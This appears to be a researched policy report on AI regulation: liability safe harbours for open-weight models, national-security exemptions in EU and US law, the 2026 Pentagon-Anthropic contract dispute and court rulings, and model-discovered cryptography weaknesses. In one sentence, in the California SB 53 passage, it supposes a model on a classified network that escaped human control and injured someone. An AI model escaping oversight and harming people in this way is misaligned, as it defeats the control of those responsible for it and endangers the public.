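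Public funding could then pay for the tests. If testing accounted for $3 million of the illustrative $5 million cost, a company with $10 million in revenue would still pay $2 million, or 20% of its revenue, for everything else. It would also have to wait for its results. Sacks's warning about queues is fair if the testing institute has too few staff, though a legal deadline would limit the delay. Anthropic has offered the government staff and computers, but a public institute that borrowed these from the companies it tested would give those companies more influence over the tests.

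A liability safe harbour would protect an open-weight developer from lawsuits over what strangers do with its model, provided the developer had met set conditions such as passing tests and publishing the results. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed something similar for developers with a certificate from an approved private body, whether their models were open or closed. Developers currently have no settled rulings to rely on, so the protection could be valuable, especially to a company that could not survive one large lawsuit. But somebody injured in an attack might then have nobody to sue if the police never find the attacker. Developers would also have less reason to take precautions beyond those the safe harbour requires.

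Leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's proposed "safe harbor" would give them that protection if they released capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Customers would get a dependable supply of American open-weight models. But the same few companies would cooperate at the frontier and supply free models below it, which could leave less room for small developers trying to sell their own.

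Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers ordinary product liability to an approval system. Liability lets companies release models without waiting for permission. It could also favour incumbents, because a large company can pay for lawyers and insurance and promise to compensate its customers. A liability safe harbour for open weights would reduce that advantage by weakening the discipline Sacks wants liability to provide.

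### Why motives do not settle the question

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition, both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. One cannot tell from the bootleggers' profits whether people drank less, and the Baptists' sincerity did not reduce those profits.

A compulsory test of whether models help with biological weapons could work in the same way. It might stop a model that would have enabled an attack, while taking a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue and delaying a new competitor by several months. Legislators would have to estimate how likely the test was to catch such a model and how much competition it would prevent, whether Amodei supported it out of fear or for profit. Likewise, Nvidia, one of the letter's signatories, would sell more chips if open models flourished, but that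 doesn't make the letter's argument about defenders wrong.

Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim. If Anthropic reports that an unreleased model is dangerous, or Nvidia says that testing would ruin small developers, officials have good reason to ask for the evidence and to get a second opinion from someone with no financial stake in the matter.

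## Exemptions for defence and national security

Many AI safety rules in Europe and the United States do not apply to armies and intelligence agencies, even when they use the same models as everyone else. A developer's contract terms may then be the main outside limit on how they use a model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over two such terms.

### How the rules exempt security work

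The EU's AI Act exempts some AI systems according to their purpose. Article 2(3), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems that any kind of entity supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption therefore covers both an army that uses targeting software and the private contractor that builds it. But a system sold for both border defence and hospital logistics stays within the Act, because its purpose is not exclusively military.

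The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's use of AI is therefore still subject to that standard, but may not be subject to the convention's oversight arrangements.

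In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. Its memorandum, M-25-21, exempts AI that is part of a "national security system". By law, these systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon. Systems used for routine administration do not count, so the Pentagon's payroll software can fall under the civilian rules. The White House kept this distinction in its June 2026 order on AI and hacking, which made one committee responsible for defending national security systems and had the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issue directives for civilian ones.

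California's exemption is narrower. SB 53 exempts a frontier developer only where the law "strictly conflicts" with the developer's contract with a federal body, and the vetoed SB 1047 had a similar clause. If a contract forbade a company to tell outsiders about a model on a classified network, the company might be unable to report to the state that the model had escaped human control and injured someone. It would still have to publish its safety framework and report incidents involving its other customers. SB 53 also lets a company remove passages from its published documents to protect national security, but it must keep the full version for five years.

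### The internal rules

Exempt agencies usually have their own rules, some of them public. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. An October 2024 Biden administration framework for other national-security uses required agencies to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons and to assess the risks of high-impact systems. The framework was public, but agencies reported on their uses inside the government, so outsiders could not check whether they followed the rules.

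An administration can also change internal rules without the legislature's approval. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy and ordered officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. His department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was already asking Anthropic for such a clause.

### One model, three customers

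Suppose a company in Paris builds an assistant on a general-purpose model and sells it to a French hospital, a police force and the army. The assistant reads reports and images and ranks cases by urgency.

| Buyer | What the assistant ranks | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Emergency patients waiting for treatment | High-risk, with duties on testing, records and human oversight |
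| Police force | Suspects, by their risk of reoffending | High-risk, but registered in a part of the EU database closed to the public |
| Army | Possible military targets | Excluded |

The duties for the hospital and the police do not apply until December 2027.

The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not its buyer. If an army hospital used the assistant for civilian patients, the Act would apply. Police who used it only to find foreign spies could argue that they were exempt. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. A terrorism investigation can easily involve both. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, fears that AI will give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity and fairness", and people on the police list would lose the Act's protections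 if the force could describe the list as national-security work.

The developer of the underlying model keeps its own duties in all three cases. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems, while the duties to test the most capable models and report serious incidents apply to models. Selling a copy to the army therefore does not exempt a model that is also on general sale. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model built only for the army, because its developer may never have put it on the market.

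If the army passes its version to a civilian disaster-relief agency, the Act covers the new use under Recital 24, part of its explanatory preamble, and the agency must make sure that the system complies. That could be difficult if the army's test results are classified, or if it trained the system on secret material that a civilian user might extract. The army can also adopt a civilian system for defence use, and the Act does not apply to that use.

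The United States would divide the three customers differently. M-25-21 covers a veterans' hospital or a federal police agency, but not a private hospital or a city police department. The army's targeting system would be exempt as a national security system.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

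Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Both sides publicly rejected much the same uses but disagreed about whether a supplier could keep a contractual right to forbid them.

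On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

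Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
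| Latest known position | Ruling in effect | Exclusion in effect; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without a fair hearing. She also found that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a risk. The government had explained its decision only in a four-page memorandum, and later backed away from the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it could not order its contractors to boycott Anthropic.

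The Washington case went directly to a federal appeals court, which in April refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage military purchasing during a war.

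Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control, which requires no bad motive. The majority also found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now count as security risks.

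The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement, because an American supplier fits the term "any person" more easily than "adversary". Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, while the majority in Washington rejected both claims.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of mission-critical technology. This argument is reasonable for a service that the supplier can interrupt, but it supports choosing another supplier more than it supports punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon could have ended the contract without calling Anthropic a risk.

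Anthropic's technical control was also much weaker than the Pentagon first suggested. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before it replaced the old one. Once installed, Claude was therefore much like a downloaded open-weight model. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract, and its remaining leverage was refusing to supply the next model.

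The Pentagon can for now exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the exclusion. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

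### Llama and the two armies

Meta banned military use of Llama, though it could not physically prevent it. On 4 November 2024 it announced that the ban would not apply to American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the exception to several allied countries. Its examples of permitted uses included software that helps technicians diagnose faults in military aircraft and a version of Llama adapted for planning operations.

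Three days before the American announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama. Six researchers, some from institutes under the army's main research academy, described a tool called ChatBIT in a June 2024 paper. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogues to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta responded that any such use was unauthorised and violated its policy.

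The paper establishes that the researchers experimented with Llama, but not that any Chinese unit used ChatBIT in the field. Meta called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant given China's much larger investment in AI. Still, the two cases show that a licence does little to restrain an army that already has the weights. Lockheed Martin had good reason to wait for permission because Meta could sue it in an American court, whereas Meta had no practical way to enforce its policy against a Chinese military institute.

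Anthropic could at least have declined to supply a better version of Claude. An open-weight developer can withhold new models from a defence department only by withholding them from everyone, including universities and hospitals. Open weights are therefore attractive to a department that wants no supplier to have a say over its operations. They also remove the limit that Anthropic, as a supplier, tried to keep, so the department's conduct depends entirely on the law, its own rules and whoever inspects it.

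### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

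The companies also said the findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have moved their switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

Government messages earlier that week had been confusing. On 2 December the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but the same day it and two other bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. They may describe different time scales, but the public lacks the information to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the danger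 was.

The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes the companies' warning that "American labs are not the only research labs".

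This arrangement depends on closed models, because anyone with access to the model that found a weakness could use it to look for that weakness again, even if the company kept its notes secret. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict access to their unreleased models, and they are adding safeguards against helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. An open-weight developer that made the same discovery before release could tell the government and cancel the upload. If it had already published the weights, others could continue the research even if the developer paused its own.

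Even with closed models, secrecy may give only temporary protection. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. Nobody has established that this lag applies to cryptography, but if it does, an open model with similar skill could appear between April and July 2027. The delay could be longer because AISI counted from public release and these models are unreleased. The two companies might finish replacing their own cryptography in time, but many banks, hospitals and public bodies could take longer.

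Someone must also decide when to reveal the weaknesses. The US government has had a published policy since 2017 for deciding whether to disclose computer vulnerabilities it knows about, but officials make those decisions in private. The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and a few officials now control the knowledge. Publishing the details immediately would be worse if they amount to instructions for an attack. An independent cryptographer with a security clearance could examine the evidence without making it public.

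### What the evidence supports

The drafting history of the EU exemption is mainly about who may regulate security work. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the EU's Council of member governments, proposed excluding national security as well. Late in the talks, negotiators adopted the present wording, which names military, defence and national-security purposes. ECNL (2022), a centre for civil-society law, had examined how the EU treaties use "military" and "defence" and found that the two terms could mean different things.

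*Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the official reasons for the exclusion, which are that EU treaties make national security the responsibility of member states and that international law governs military operations. Neither reason depends on evidence that military AI is safe. *The AI Act National Security Exception* says the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In a 2020 case brought by Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government that made telecoms companies hand over data could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security.

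Armed forces have practical reasons to keep test results and incident reports about their AI models secret. If an army published the conditions in which its model fails to recognise a tank, an enemy would use them to disguise its tanks. Test data can reveal an intelligence source, and a public incident report could tell an attacker that an operation had worked. A civilian regulator may also lack the staff to assess a weapon. These reasons justify withholding some information from the public, but not from every independent inspector.

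Public audits suggest that such inspection is useful. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general examined how four military organisations and two contractors protected AI data and technology, and found that they had not consistently used basic measures such as strong passwords and checks for unusual network activity. The inspector general could publish these findings without exposing any operation. However, the audit covered only security and did not examine whether the AI made harmful mistakes. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA also evaluated the NSA's use of AI in 2022, and the American Civil Liberties Union later sued for records on the subject.

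Most documented incidents are known because the accident was too visible to hide or because someone spoke to reporters. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. An official American review later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust it. Patriot's software was far simpler than a modern AI model, but the case shows that giving people a formal role in a system's decisions can fail to prevent its errors.

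The evidence on newer systems is harder to assess. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence. Neither side has published records that would settle the dispute. In 2026 the US military confirmed using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, with humans making the final decisions. Human approval is weak evidence of safety without figures on how often people reject the tools' advice.

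Secret work can still receive outside review. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and reviews some government surveillance. An opinion declassified in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched a database of intercepted communications more than 278,000 times. Reviewers with access to the search records had found the violations, which the people affected could not have detected. The court could not undo the searches, and the public learned of them late, but the review produced evidence without revealing live operations.

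A lack of known harm from exempt AI is weak evidence that it is safe. If a secret system makes five harmful mistakes in a year, and each independently has a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that the public hears of none is 0.9^5, or about 59%. An audit can provide much better evidence. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen decisions out of many thousands and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time. The inspectors would need access to classified records and a reliable way to recognise mistakes, but they could publish the error rate without naming a target.
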